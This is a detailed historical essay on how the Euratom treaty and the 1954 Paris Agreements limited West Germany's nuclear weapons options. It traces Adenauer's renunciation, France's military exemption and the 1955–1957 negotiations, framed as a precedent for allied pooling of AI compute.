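# How Euratom constrained West Germany's nuclear weapons options, and what that suggests for pooling AI compute

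## West Germany's nuclear position before Euratom, 1945–1955

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, by treaty in 1957 to develop civil nuclear energy together. The treaty put the members' civil nuclear materials under common inspection and gave the Community legal title to the most dangerous of them. It also let members keep materials for their armed forces outside the system, which France did, and it tested a bomb in 1960. West Germany built a large nuclear industry but no bomb. Few other allies have pooled a technology with both civil and military uses, so Euratom is an obvious precedent for the idea that allied states might jointly own, supply or supervise AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

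West Germany was already under substantial nuclear restrictions when the Euratom treaty came, which affects how much of the country's restraint the treaty can explain. The Allies had banned nuclear work outright during the occupation. In October 1954, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons, but only on West Germany's own territory.

### How civil nuclear work leads towards a bomb

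A fission bomb needs kilograms of a material whose atoms can split in a runaway chain reaction. Weapon builders have used enriched uranium or plutonium.

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while bomb designers prefer about 90. Most of the separation work comes early, when there is still a great mass of uranium-238 to remove. Under typical plant settings, bringing natural uranium to 4 per cent takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach 90, so a country that enriches its own reactor fuel on a large scale has done most of the enrichment work for a bomb. American export policy in the 1950s used 20 per cent as the dividing line. A US government paper of about 1957, in the document collection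 of the organisation ICAAD, describes uranium below that level as not of "weapons quality".

Enrichment was enormously expensive at the time. *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957* (Skogmar, 1999) estimates that American enrichment plants used about 12 per cent of the electricity produced in the United States in 1956.

Plutonium was the cheaper route. Any reactor that burns uranium makes some, because uranium-238 captures neutrons and decays into plutonium over the following days. A chemical process called reprocessing then separates the plutonium from the used fuel. A natural-uranium reactor makes a little under a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces, so a small 1.5-megawatt reactor running all year makes about 500 grams. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms.

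In the Euratom treaty, "special fissile materials" means plutonium, enriched uranium and the rarer uranium-233. Safeguards are the records, measurements and inspections used to check whether such material is where its holder has declared it to be and is used as declared. Euratom requires operators to keep and present operating records so that inspectors can account for ores, source materials and special fissile materials, according to a summary in a document held by the Austrian Parliament. Safeguards cannot physically stop a government from taking the material, but they make it more likely that others will notice.

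A state has a nuclear option when it could build a weapon within a foreseeable time if its government decided to. In *Bonn und die Bombe*, the political scientist Matthias Küntzel uses the specialists' term "stand-by programme" for a civil programme that a government could turn to weapons at short notice. The term is hard for historians to apply because reactors and laboratories look much the same whether or not anyone wanted the option.

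### The occupation ban and the European Defence Community

The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* traces Western worry about a German bomb to Germany's atomic bomb project during the Second World War. After 1945 the occupying powers forbade the country any significant nuclear activity. Allied Law No. 22, which kept atomic energy under the control of the three Western occupiers, was still in force in March 1954, when the Foreign Office minister Anthony Nutting described the position to the House of Commons (Hansard 1954). By then the Allies had begun to license other industrial goods for Western defence, but they kept the atomic prohibitions in place.

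Küntzel reports that the United States tacitly overlooked some breaches of the ban and that German firms moved some production capacity abroad. Industry wanted the ban lifted. In April 1953 W. A. Menne, who headed the West German association of chemical industries, urged the Bonn government to join in building a reactor. According to Physics Today's *Notes from Abroad* (1953), he argued that the country could not otherwise remain a first-class industrial power.

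To rearm West Germany, the Allies had to replace the ban with an agreement it could sign. The first attempt was the European Defence Community, a plan for a joint army of the same six states that later founded Euratom. They signed its treaty on 27 May 1952. Article 107 barred members from making, importing, exporting or researching war material without a licence from the Community's executive, the Commissariat. For a special list of weapons that included atomic ones, the Commissariat could grant licences in "strategically exposed areas" only if the Council of member governments agreed unanimously.

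The treaty's phrase "strategically exposed" referred to West Germany. The UK Foreign Office's *German Chancellor's Undertaking Not to Manufacture Atomic, Chemical, or Biological Weapons* (1966), a confidential paper now in the National Security Archive, explains that the treaty could not name the country because it rested on equal treatment of its members. Adenauer instead identified West Germany in letters to the other governments. In the letter to the Dutch foreign minister, reproduced in the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad (1952), he accepted that the country was exposed and that refusing it licences would not count as discrimination. His condition was that German troops fare no worse than other contingents in the supply of such weapons, wherever the weapons came from. Adenauer was therefore already treating the manufacture and possession of weapons as separate matters in 1952.

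Another letter of the same date, which Nutting also described to the Commons, went much further. In it Adenauer undertook to introduce laws against developing, producing or possessing atomic weapons, and against importing or producing nuclear fuel except in very small quantities. The threshold for nuclear fuel came out of talks that winter. A draft in a telegram of February 1952 (US State Department, 1952) would have exempted production of less than 500 grams of nuclear fuel a year, and it counted uranium as nuclear fuel if it contained more than 2.1 per cent uranium-235. At 500 grams a year, West Germany would have needed about twelve years to produce enough plutonium for one Nagasaki bomb. The reactor limit that Küntzel lists, 1.5 megawatts of heat, is the same limit expressed as reactor power.

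Adenauer had opposed these terms. Küntzel quotes an account in which Adenauer declared that no chancellor could accept such obligations, objecting to the discrimination rather than to the loss of the weapons. He gave way at a foreign ministers' conference in London in February 1952.

The terms never took effect because the French parliament rejected the treaty in August 1954. Article 107 also applied to France. The restrictions were looser there because France was not "exposed", but it would still have needed a licence to produce atomic weapons. Skogmar writes that influential people in Paris read the treaty as ruling out a French bomb, and that this was one reason parliament rejected it. The replacement therefore had to restrict West Germany without restricting France.

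### What Adenauer gave up in October 1954

Nine governments, the six together with Britain, the United States and Canada, met in London from 28 September to 3 October 1954 to find that replacement. According to the British paper in the National Security Archive, France wanted complete freedom to make every kind of weapon, all of them wanted West Germany barred from making certain kinds, and West Germany wanted no discriminatory clauses. A unilateral promise could satisfy everyone where no treaty text could, and Adenauer made one. The verbatim record shows that he offered "quite voluntarily" to renounce the manufacture of atomic, biological and chemical weapons, and said expressly that an exposed zone was not his reason.

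The promise became part of the Paris Agreements, signed on 23 October. These brought West Germany into NATO and created the Western European Union (WEU), a defence body that was to record and police the promise. Protocol III, which covered armaments, came into force on 6 May 1955, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol No.III on the Control of Armaments* (1954).

In the *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, the Federal Republic undertakes "not to manufacture in its territory any atomic weapons", or any chemical or biological ones, and agrees to supervision. An annex defines an atomic weapon broadly enough to include any part or material especially designed for one. The collection's introduction describes West Germany as renouncing the development, production and use of atomic weapons, but the protocol's text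 rules out only production, and only on German soil.

So the promise did not cover possessing weapons, buying or receiving them from another state, or making them abroad, alone or with a partner. It also left civilian nuclear work almost untouched, because the same annex excludes all equipment, installations and substances used for civilian purposes or for research. The definition of nuclear fuel repeats the 1952 draft nearly word for word, including the 2.1 per cent threshold, but omits the sentence about 500 grams.

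| | Undertakings of May 1952, never in force | Declaration of October 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | No development, manufacture or possession | No manufacture on West German territory |
| Plutonium, and uranium enriched above 2.1 per cent | At most 500 grams a year, made or imported | No limit |
| Stocks of natural uranium | At most 18 tonnes | No limit |
| Reactors | At most 1.5 megawatts of heat | No limit |
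| Military nuclear research | Forbidden | Not mentioned |

The left-hand column follows Küntzel, who regards the change as a triumph for Adenauer. The American cables he cites partly support him. They show that between the London and Paris meetings Britain proposed keeping a quota but doubling it to 1,000 grams, and that Adenauer refused any general limit and would consider ceilings only for a transitional five years. But Küntzel goes too far when he concludes that Adenauer had freed civil nuclear work from every restriction. On 24 November Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told the Commons that Adenauer had given the British government a separate undertaking on civil nuclear power (Hansard for that day). Whatever its terms, this undertaking was not part of the protocol, so the WEU did not supervise it.

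On 27 October, four days after the signing, the German physicist Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in the wartime bomb project, met American, British and French officials in Washington. According to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation with British, French, and German Embassy Officials* (1954), he reaffirmed that West Germany would make no atomic weapons. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* describes plans for a reactor within two years, heavy water, refined uranium and later, perhaps, an enrichment plant. Heisenberg explained that the planners had worked within the Defence Community's limits, and that more was possible now that those limits were gone.

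The gap on possession seems to have been deliberate. Johann Adolf Graf von Kielmansegg, the officer who accompanied Adenauer in London and considered himself the author of the declaration, later said that the German side had taken care to renounce only manufacture. The words "in its territory" are harder to explain. They were not in Adenauer's spoken offer; a working group added them when it turned the offer into a text, and it seems to have kept no record of its discussions. In 1966 the Foreign Office guessed that the drafters still had exposed zones in mind, and noted that West Germany, unlike some of the others, had no territory elsewhere. It doubted that anyone present had seen a loophole. This account was reconstructed twelve years later by a government that had accepted the wording, but nothing in the record contradicts it.

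The British paper also shows that the gap on imports was smaller in practice than in law. NATO decided by unanimity what arms the forces under its command should have, and nearly all West German forces were under its command. The WEU powers had to agree unanimously on arms limits for internal defence forces. A few training and supply units stayed under national command, and NATO judged whether their size and purpose were suitable. An Arms Control Agency was to check the stocks. West Germany could therefore accept nuclear weapons from an ally without breaking its pledge, but it could hardly arm its forces with them against the wishes of its other allies.

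The protocol was also unequal in that it recorded a nuclear renunciation only by West Germany. Under a separate article, once a state that had "not given up the right to produce" such weapons began effective production on the European mainland, the WEU Council would set the size of its stocks by majority vote. France kept the right to make a bomb and accepted, at most, that its partners would have a say in how many it held.

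Eden assured the Commons on 25 October that no one had pressed Adenauer, and that the declaration was "a voluntary act" (Hansard). Küntzel dismisses this, and on the main point he is right, since the Western Allies would not have granted sovereignty and NATO membership without some such promise. Yet Adenauer seemed to think he had given up little. According to the historian Hans-Peter Schwarz's *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, he told his party's board on 11 October that a hydrogen bomb cost ten million dollars, that West Germany was obviously in no position to make one, and that he had already renounced such weapons in the Defence Community treaty. He said that repeating the offer had deprived Pierre Mendès-France, the French prime minister, of a large part of his case for a strong control body.

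### The Dulles story

Adenauer also believed that the promise could lapse. Under a rule of international law called *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"), a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty. In his 1966 memoirs, Adenauer wrote that after the declaration John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, walked round the conference table and said, loudly enough for the whole room to hear, that the promise was surely subject to this rule. By his account, Adenauer agreed just as loudly and nobody objected. If so, the United States, the most powerful government in the room, had accepted in front of the others that West Germany could be released from its promise if circumstances changed.

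The exchange probably did not happen like that. Kielmansegg, the only other German present, wrote to Schwarz in 1989 that neither Adenauer nor Dulles had used the phrase. In his version, Dulles came over to thank Adenauer and said he understood what the renunciation meant to him and why he might worry about the future. Adenauer then asked Kielmansegg to tell Dulles that he first wanted the twelve divisions the Allies had agreed West Germany should raise, and that they could talk further after that. Dulles smiled and left the room.

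Kielmansegg was recalling events from thirty-five years earlier, but he had no evident stake in the answer, whereas Adenauer had been telling his version to Allied diplomats since the late 1950s, when it was useful to him. The declaration itself also mentions no such condition. Skogmar writes that a reference to the rule "further qualified" it, but the published text does not support this and points slightly the other way. Adenauer's list also covered long-range missiles, larger warships and strategic bombers, and the protocol allowed the WEU to lift the ban on these by a two-thirds vote, but it included no procedure for lifting the ban on atomic weapons.

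There is little doubt that Adenauer saw the declaration as conditional. He told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, in July 1962 that it held only while circumstances stayed the same, and in January 1963 that West Germany wanted no atomic bombs unless world developments forced it to acquire them. Schwarz, who is more sympathetic to Adenauer than Küntzel is, also finds that he was never willing to accept non-nuclear status permanently. This view gave his government a reason to keep its nuclear option open. It is unclear whether West Germany's allies would have accepted his interpretation, and no one seems to have asked them in 1954.

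### Bonn and Paris in 1955

West Germany could at first make little use of its freedom to build. Skogmar writes that it had to bridge a ten-year gap before it had any nuclear infrastructure, and that it had no uranium resources. The large German deposits lay in Saxony and Thuringia, in the Soviet zone. Heinz Krekeler, who represented Bonn in Washington in these years and later sat on Euratom's first commission, discussed the "desolate state" (the wording is from the interview summary) of German science and technology after the war in an oral history interview with the American Institute of Physics. The federal government had no ministry for atomic energy until 1955 (Wirtz 1965, in *Evolution of Organizations and Programs in the Field of Atomic Energy*).

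France was well ahead by continental standards, but Skogmar puts its programme at about a tenth of the British one and a hundredth of the American. France had a state atomic energy commission and reactors that burned natural uranium and made plutonium, the cheaper of the two bomb materials. It had found substantial ore at home and was working with the United States on deposits in Morocco. Keeping a weapon possible had always been a governing principle of the programme. At the end of 1954 the government permitted secret studies of a nuclear weapon and a nuclear submarine, and in May 1955, the month the Paris Agreements took effect, it set aside secret funds for them.

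France could not enrich uranium, and late in 1954 its atomic energy commission asked Britain for help with an enrichment plant. Britain was keen to help, hoping to sell reactors in return, but had to refuse in February 1955 because the United States objected under its agreements with Britain. France could make plutonium but needed partners for enriched uranium, while West Germany needed partners for nearly everything, including fuel. Skogmar names the United States and Britain as the likeliest partners for West Germany, with France only a possibility.

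## The negotiations: how France won an exemption and West Germany accepted it, 1955–1957

French officials worried that West Germany might choose the United States as its nuclear partner. According to the historian Segers, in *Zwischen Pax Americana und Pakt Atomica*, the French foreign ministry expected such a partnership to come at France's expense, and its officials saw a European atomic community as the remedy. One of them wrote in a note of 14 April 1955 that a community would, in the long run, stop Germany from pursuing atomic work on its own, and that limited cooperation, for example on enrichment, could profit industrialists in both countries in the short run.

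Others in Paris were thinking about the bomb. At a secret meeting on 26 December 1954, Mendès-France told ministers that the world was divided into the atomic powers and the rest. He wanted France to join the atomic powers as soon as possible, not least because Adenauer's renunciation had just given France a lead over Germany. In March 1955 the national defence committee rejected the idea of a European nuclear force. Skogmar writes that the committee also accepted that France could not carry out a full civil and military programme alone, and it asked the foreign minister to look for a European organisation that could help. So France wanted partners to share the cost of its nuclear industry, but not control of any weapons.

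Edgar Faure, who succeeded Mendès-France, publicly opposed military uses of nuclear energy, but the French atomic energy commission kept preparing for a bomb. On 22 April Faure's cabinet endorsed an atomic community.

### Monnet's design and Pinay's warning

Jean Monnet, the French official who was Euratom's chief promoter, wanted it instead to be exclusively peaceful and to treat its members equally. He presided over the European Coal and Steel Community, in which the six had placed those two industries under a common authority, and he wanted to do the same for atomic energy, but only on those conditions. He thought Europe needed no bomb of its own because the American one already protected it.

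Monnet later brought together party and trade union leaders from the six countries in an Action Committee for the United States of Europe. On 18 January 1956 the committee adopted a resolution that set out the full design. A supranational authority would have the sole right to buy nuclear fuels, would own them, and would ensure that members used them only for peaceful purposes. This would have prevented every member, including France, from building a bomb under national control. West Germany's Social Democrats supported the plan because they wanted to rule out nuclear weapons for both West Germany and France.

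By then Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister in charge of the negotiations, had known for four months that France would refuse. The foreign ministers of the six countries had met at Messina in Sicily on 1 and 2 June 1955 to discuss an atomic community, which France wanted, and a common market, which mattered more to West Germany and the Benelux countries. They handed both projects to a committee under Spaak. Louis Armand, a director at the French atomic energy commission, led the group that drafted the nuclear plan. He proposed a common enrichment plant and a supply monopoly for the new community, but did not mention weapons, so as not to disturb public opinion in the member states.

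On 6 September the ministers met again, at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Antoine Pinay, the French foreign minister, took Spaak aside and told him that France would under no circumstances give up the military use of atomic energy to join. He argued that the French parliament would never approve a community that stood in the way. Segers takes the scene from Spaak's memoirs, in which Spaak wrote that he had taken good note of the warning. His later conduct bears this out, since he looked for formulas that would postpone a French bomb and never proposed one that would rule it out for good.

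### Strauss against the supply monopoly

In October 1955 Adenauer appointed Franz Josef Strauss as West Germany's first minister for atomic questions. Strauss set out to defeat both the supply monopoly and common ownership. The monopoly would have required producers to offer their nuclear materials to Euratom and users to buy only from Euratom. Under common ownership, Euratom would have kept legal title to the material even while a firm was using it.

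Many of the objections were economic. Ludwig Erhard, the economics minister, and most of German industry regarded the plan as French state planning under a European name. Only France and Belgium had known uranium deposits, so German buyers feared for their share if a common agency allocated the uranium. Skogmar adds that they suspected that common ownership would expose their plants to industrial espionage. *L'Allemagne face à l'Euratom* (Morel, 1956), a French article written during the dispute, reports a speech by the banker Hermann Abs to the Munich Export Club in December 1955. Abs complained that German scientists would have to share their laboratory results, while their partners could withhold their own by citing military secrecy. This fear was reasonable, since West Germany had no military programme that would let it do the same.

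Strauss also doubted that the French had much to teach. He told American officials in May 1956 that without Britain, Euratom would be five blind men and one half-blind man, France. He wanted to work directly with the Americans and the British.

According to Skogmar, Strauss also admitted in private that his motive was largely political: he wanted to keep the nuclear option open for Germany, and a free market in nuclear materials suited that purpose better than a monopoly. Spaak thought that Strauss mainly wanted to prevent France from enjoying a privileged position. The two explanations are compatible, since Strauss had reason to resent a treaty that reserved for France the option he wanted for Germany.

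On 18 April 1956 the British MP William Warbey told the House of Commons that if West German industry developed its reactors outside a body such as Euratom, nothing would stop the country from making the weapons it had renounced. Replying for the government, R. A. Butler pointed to Adenauer's own statement on the matter, "which may be reassuring" (Hansard, 1956). Butler also confirmed that Britain would look sympathetically on German requests for civil nuclear help, so Strauss could seek help outside Euratom.

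Strauss prevailed at first, in the autumn of 1955. The cabinet instructed its delegation to withhold approval from Armand's report, and the delegation did so on 4 November. Armand consulted Spaak and submitted the report anyway.

### American pressure on Bonn

The pressure that Strauss met from Washington was partly the work of his own colleagues. The United States took no part in the talks, but it had more to offer than any participant, and Euratom's supporters in the West German government asked it to use that advantage. In September 1955 the foreign minister, Heinrich von Brentano, told Dulles that a clear American statement in favour of an atomic community would be very helpful. On 20 October Carl Friedrich Ophüls, the ambassador in Brussels, suggested that Washington stress that a bilateral agreement would bring West Germany no advantage over Euratom. Four days later the State Department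 told its embassy in Bonn to stop Euratom's opponents from using the prospect of a bilateral deal to defeat the project, and Strauss and Brentano soon received a secret memorandum to that effect.

Dulles told President Eisenhower in January 1956 that he supported the plan because a common authority over civil nuclear work would make it simpler to control military uses in the six countries and would tie Germany more firmly to Western Europe. Skogmar thinks the second aim mattered more to Dulles. The US Atomic Energy Commission was less enthusiastic. Its chairman, Admiral Lewis Strauss, distrusted the French and disliked what he called the plan's socialist aspects, meaning the supply monopoly.

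Dulles never fully used his strongest leverage, which was to refuse the Germans nuclear help outside Euratom. In February René Mayer, Monnet's successor at the Coal and Steel Community, told him that the key to Euratom was American unwillingness to make a bilateral agreement with the Germans. Dulles replied that he could hardly tell the Germans that Euratom was their only way to American help until the other five had made their positions clear. That same month the United States signed a research agreement with Bonn. According to Morel, it covered six kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, and required the Germans to return the used fuel. It could not take effect before November 1956, because Adenauer had promised in a letter attached to the Paris Agreements to hold no more than 3.5 kilograms of uranium-235 for two years. That promise may be the separate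 civil undertaking Eden had mentioned to the Commons.

German industry wanted an agreement for power reactors, but the United States was slow to conclude one. On 30 March 1956 Dulles told his embassies that the United States could give "substantially greater resources" to a truly integrated community than to countries separately. Segers writes that in June the United States concluded a bilateral agreement with France while drawing out the talks with West Germany. Skogmar lists a West German agreement in June as well, in a footnote, so the difference in treatment may have been smaller than Segers suggests.

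When Strauss visited Washington in May to find out how firm the Americans were, Dulles denied that Euratom's controls would destroy free enterprise. He added that it was most important for the controls to work, because reactors produced plutonium as a by-product. A few days before the ministers' next conference, in Venice, the State Department sent all six governments a memorandum stating that Euratom needed an authority over nuclear fuel as complete as ownership, whether or not the treaty used that word. Skogmar notes that this was the only condition the Americans set for their cooperation.

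France did not get what it wanted from Washington either. In December 1955 a State Department office proposed helping the six to build a common enrichment plant, perhaps in the Saar, under joint controls that would keep its product in peaceful use. The Atomic Energy Commission rejected the idea. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, argued that slowing the spread of weapons meant keeping the French away from the main enrichment process. On 22 February 1956 Eisenhower instead offered 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for power and research reactors abroad, so Europe could buy enriched fuel from America but would get no American help in making its own.

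### A moratorium that cost France nothing

Monnet's resolution had made the French bomb a public issue. On 3 February 1956 the American ambassador in Paris, Douglas Dillon, warned that France might reject Euratom altogether if it had to renounce nuclear weapons, and that any sign of American support for renunciation would make rejection certain. Monnet also begged the Americans to keep out of the argument. Three days later Mayer and the French ambassador told Dulles that France would never permanently renounce nuclear weapons while other countries had them. Dulles then suggested a pause of perhaps five years, during which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain might agree to abolish theirs.

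Christian Pineau, who had replaced Pinay, made a similar proposal to the other five ministers in Brussels on 11 and 12 February. France expected to need about five years before it had a bomb to test, so a five-year pause would not slow it down. On 15 February the West German cabinet agreed that it would be an illusion to expect the community to remain purely civil.

Spaak's committee finished its report in April 1956. The heads of delegation wrote only that the question of weapons was a grave political one beyond their competence. Spaak addressed it himself in a letter to the foreign ministers on 26 April, proposing that members neither make nor test nuclear weapons for five years. According to Skogmar, Euratom would then vote on whether they regained the right. Deschamps, in *Euratom and France's military plans*, dates the proposal to May 1955, before the committee existed, but the letter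 is from April 1956.

Taken literally, Spaak's plan would have constrained France considerably, because it covered manufacture as well as testing and gave France's partners a say in what happened afterwards. The French government, under pressure from supporters of a bomb, chose to read it much more narrowly, as a commitment not to explode a device for four or five years while its domestic programme continued as before.

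The Americans also liked the moratorium because, while France observed it, Bonn would have less cause to complain of discrimination and seek an end to its own ban. In the spring of 1956, Morel had likewise predicted that West Germany might demand the repeal of its renunciation if the other countries would not limit themselves to peaceful uses.

At Venice on 29 and 30 May, the West Germans demanded that Euratom inspect any military use of atomic energy under the same rules as civil use, but they still agreed to start drafting the treaties. French diplomats correctly concluded that Bonn would not make military equality a condition of joining.

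The French National Assembly debated Euratom from 5 to 11 July 1956. Guy Mollet, the prime minister and a former member of Monnet's Action Committee, assured the deputies that Euratom would not obstruct the military programme in any way, since no test would take place before January 1961. They approved the project by 332 votes to 181. Segers observes that Mollet's assurance made a moratorium clause unnecessary, and the treaty did not include one. France did not yet have a bomb when Mollet gave the assurance, and it tested one in 1960, before the date he had given.

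### Why Bonn moved

After the vote in Paris, West Germany was the main obstacle. It still opposed the supply monopoly and common ownership, and it objected to unequal inspection. But Adenauer had never agreed with Strauss about the value of the project. On 19 January 1956, the day after Monnet's committee adopted its resolution, he had sent his ministers a binding directive to carry out the Messina programme. In that directive, *Richtlinien von Konrad Adenauer für die deutsche Europapolitik* (Adenauer 1956), he argued that lasting good relations with France were possible only through European integration, and that a united Europe would strengthen Bonn's hand in talks on security and German reunification. He also argued that world opinion did not separate peaceful uses of atomic energy from the ability to make bombs, so foreigners would meet a purely national German scheme with the greatest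 distrust. He concluded that West Germany could not refuse common management of certain materials if security required it.

Resistance continued after the directive, and events in the summer and autumn of 1956 gave Adenauer further reasons to overcome it. On 13 July the *New York Times* reported a plan by Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, to rely more on nuclear weapons and make deep cuts in conventional forces, above all those overseas. Adenauer was appalled. By his count, the Soviet zone of Germany had more than 250,000 men under arms. If they started something like a civil war across the border, he reasoned, the Americans would have to look on, because intervening would mean atomic war. A West German army without nuclear weapons, he said, would be cattle for slaughter. On 20 September he told his party's board that it was intolerable for other peoples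 if only two great states possessed such weapons, a remark that reminds Schwarz of de Gaulle. According to Segers, he also thought Bonn should reopen the question of the 1954 renunciation.

Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal Company, also in July, supported the same conclusion. Adenauer blamed the Americans for provoking it by withdrawing their money from the Aswan dam, and he found Europe's powerlessness frightening. Max Kohnstamm, Monnet's closest aide, made a more practical argument, writing to Franz Etzel that the crisis showed how dangerous it was to depend on the Middle East for energy. Etzel, the German vice-president of the Coal and Steel Community, had considerable influence with Adenauer, and on 27 September he urged the chancellor to move towards the French position on both the supply monopoly and ownership.

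Meanwhile the French were hinting at military cooperation. On 17 September Maurice Faure, state secretary at the foreign ministry, visited Bonn for talks on Euratom. Towards the end he remarked that the Paris Agreements forbade West Germany to produce nuclear weapons but not to possess them, a gap the German side had left open in its 1954 renunciation. He added that if political developments required it, Germany too would have to have nuclear weapons. After Adenauer and Mollet met on 29 September, they announced that they would study a European armaments community. French and German officials had also discussed a joint enrichment plant. Segers argues that Paris deliberately suggested a connection between defence cooperation and Euratom, and the sequence of the talks supports him, although none of this amounted to an offer of weapons.

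The Common Market gave Bonn a more ordinary reason to accept Euratom. The French Assembly had voted for Euratom, but France still had many reservations about a customs union and might well have approved the atomic treaty while letting the other wait. Bonn therefore insisted on formally linking the treaties so that neither could pass without the other. This kept France from taking Euratom alone, but it also meant that a West German refusal on Euratom would endanger the Common Market, which Bonn wanted more. According to Deschamps, Adenauer finally gave way on inspection because he was determined to save the Common Market.

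France and West Germany were also close to settling their older dispute over the Saar, which helped the negotiations. Adenauer told his party colleagues on 20 September that only two points remained open, according to minutes published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (1956).

### What Adenauer told his cabinet on 5 October 1956

The cabinet met on 5 October to instruct its delegation for the next ministers' conference. Strauss said that Euratom was more of a sacrifice than an advantage for West Germany. Adenauer sharply contradicted him, saying he wanted to use Euratom as the quickest route to gaining the possibility of producing nuclear weapons.

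The remark is reasonably well documented. Segers quotes it from an extract of the cabinet's short minutes, marked secret, which he found in the papers of Etzel and of Karl Carstens, a senior Foreign Office official. He also cites the published edition of the cabinet minutes. He gives the remark great weight, concluding that Adenauer's reasons for moving towards France had no direct connection with the Euratom negotiations, because the chancellor was interested above all in obtaining nuclear weapons.

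Other evidence from these months fits that reading, including the complaints to the party board two weeks earlier and the hints from Faure. Schwarz reports that a few weeks after Suez, Adenauer told Mollet he felt uneasy about having a friend with nuclear weapons and none himself. Mollet answered that in that case they must have their own in five years, and Adenauer was very pleased.

Still, the remark is weaker evidence than Segers suggests. Short minutes summarise what a speaker said, so the exact wording may be the clerk's. Even taken as written, the sentence refers to the *possibility* of producing weapons, not a decision to build them. Adenauer was also overruling Strauss, the minister who cared most about that option, and the argument most likely to persuade Strauss was that Euratom would serve it. Schwarz has no doubt that Adenauer wanted to keep the option open, but finds that he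 never thought it wise to follow France towards a national bomb. Doing so would have meant defying the powers West Germany depended on in a crisis, and the attempt would have been politically ruinous at home.

It is also unclear from the minutes how Euratom could have been the quickest route to anything of the kind. The treaty under negotiation would have given inspectors access to West German plants and Euratom control over their fuel. Adenauer may have been thinking of an enrichment plant shared with France, or of French goodwill in general.

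Adenauer twice told reluctant ministers to accept Euratom, but for different reasons. In his directive of January 1956 he argued that it would calm foreign fears of a German bomb, and in October that it would bring the means of making one closer. He may have believed both, since a West Germany that its neighbours trusted could hope for more from them later. He chose each argument to suit the occasion, so we cannot simply assume that the October one was his real motive and the January one a cover.

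The West German foreign ministry's *Bericht des Auswärtigen Amts über die Fortsetzung der europäischen Integration* (1956), dated 19 October, summarised the results of the same meeting. The cabinet wanted Euratom to inspect military and peaceful uses in the same way. It also wanted the exchange of information to cover the military side in full, with no general staff able to veto what a member reported. These demands fit a government that wanted equality with France better than one that planned to build a bomb under Euratom's cover. They could equally have been a bargaining position that the cabinet expected France to refuse. Either way, the cabinet did not instruct its negotiators to secure a military exemption for West Germany.

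The same summary dates the main German concession earlier. Segers writes that the cabinet accepted the supply monopoly around the beginning of November, and an American diplomat in Bonn later traced the concession to the meeting of 6 November. By the ministry's account, the cabinet had already accepted central supply in principle on 5 October, subject to conditions on price, shortages and a review after four years. The ministry favoured Euratom and may have overstated how willing its colleagues were. Even so, the terms it listed are close to those that Segers reports a month later, so Bonn had most of its concession ready before the Suez crisis reached its height.

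### Paris, 6 November 1956

The ministers' conference of 20 and 21 October failed over the Common Market. France was demanding, among other things, that its partners bring their social costs into line with its own. For a time Adenauer considered an alternative, and on 24 October he told Erhard to encourage British plans for a large free trade area among the WEU countries. The WEU appealed to him because it included Britain and because, Segers argues, West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons within it without breaking the Paris Agreements.

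Yet Adenauer remained open to Euratom. Strauss had become defence minister on 16 October, and two weeks later Adenauer told the American ambassador, James Conant, that Strauss was now busy with other things and that concessions on Euratom were possible. On 3 November the French ambassador in Bonn reported that he had told Adenauer of the plans for joint defence work and that Adenauer had responded very warmly.

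On 4 November the Red Army began to crush the Hungarian uprising. The next day British and French paratroops landed at Port Said, and the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent London and Paris letters threatening a wider war. Strauss asked the West German cabinet whether the United States and the Soviet Union had a tacit nuclear pact, a "Pakt atomica", at Europe's expense. Adenauer was already on the night train to Paris when he learned of the letters.

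Adenauer found that the French government seriously expected a missile attack on Paris. He told Mollet that the moment had come for Western Europe to unite "contre l'Amérique" (against America), and asked whether the Americans would fight if the Soviet Union attacked France and Britain. Dulles gave the French ambassador in Washington an evasive answer. In the afternoon Anthony Eden, by now the British prime minister, telephoned to say that he had accepted American demands for a ceasefire. Adenauer advised Mollet to do the same and, according to Pineau's memoirs, added that now they must make Europe. Soon afterwards the two men approved, without objection, compromises on both treaties that Carstens and the French official Robert Marjolin had worked out.

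The Suez crisis surely explains why two tired leaders agreed so quickly. It explains the terms less well, because officials had already drafted them and the West German cabinet had already accepted the main nuclear one. Suez makes a good story, which has encouraged people to credit it with the result.

### The settlement of January and February 1957

The November meeting did not settle who would own the materials or how far inspection would extend into France's military programme. The table below combines the Auswärtiges Amt's summary with accounts by Segers, Skogmar and Deschamps.

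| Issue | What France wanted | West German position in October 1956 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | None of military plants | Equal for military and civil uses | Defence facilities exempt (January 1957) |
| French bomb research | Freedom to continue | Inspection and full exchange of information | Freedom to prepare a test within four years (November 1956) |
| Supply | A Euratom monopoly | A monopoly with conditions, lapsing after four years unless ministers renewed it | A monopoly with exceptions for shortage and abusive terms, and a weaker review (November 1956) |
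| Ownership | Euratom owns nuclear materials | Leave the question out of the treaty | Euratom owns only special fissile materials, and holders keep the use of them (February 1957) |
| Enrichment | A plant with common funding | No commitment | No commitment |
| Common Market | No firm link with Euratom | Both treaties together | Both treaties together |

France got everything it had asked for on inspection. As Skogmar explains, France could look into the whole West German nuclear sector, while West Germany could look only into the part of the French sector that France itself classed as civil. Bonn had complained about this imbalance for more than a year, but Adenauer eventually accepted it without getting a matching right for West Germany.

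The question of ownership took longer to settle. On 13 November Mollet wrote to Adenauer to press for the American model, in which the public authority held title to the material. He had a practical reason, which was that the Americans wanted Euratom to own what they supplied. Adenauer replied two months later, on 14 January 1957. He agreed that Euratom would need large quantities from the United States, but said the six should try to persuade Washington that legal title made no difference.

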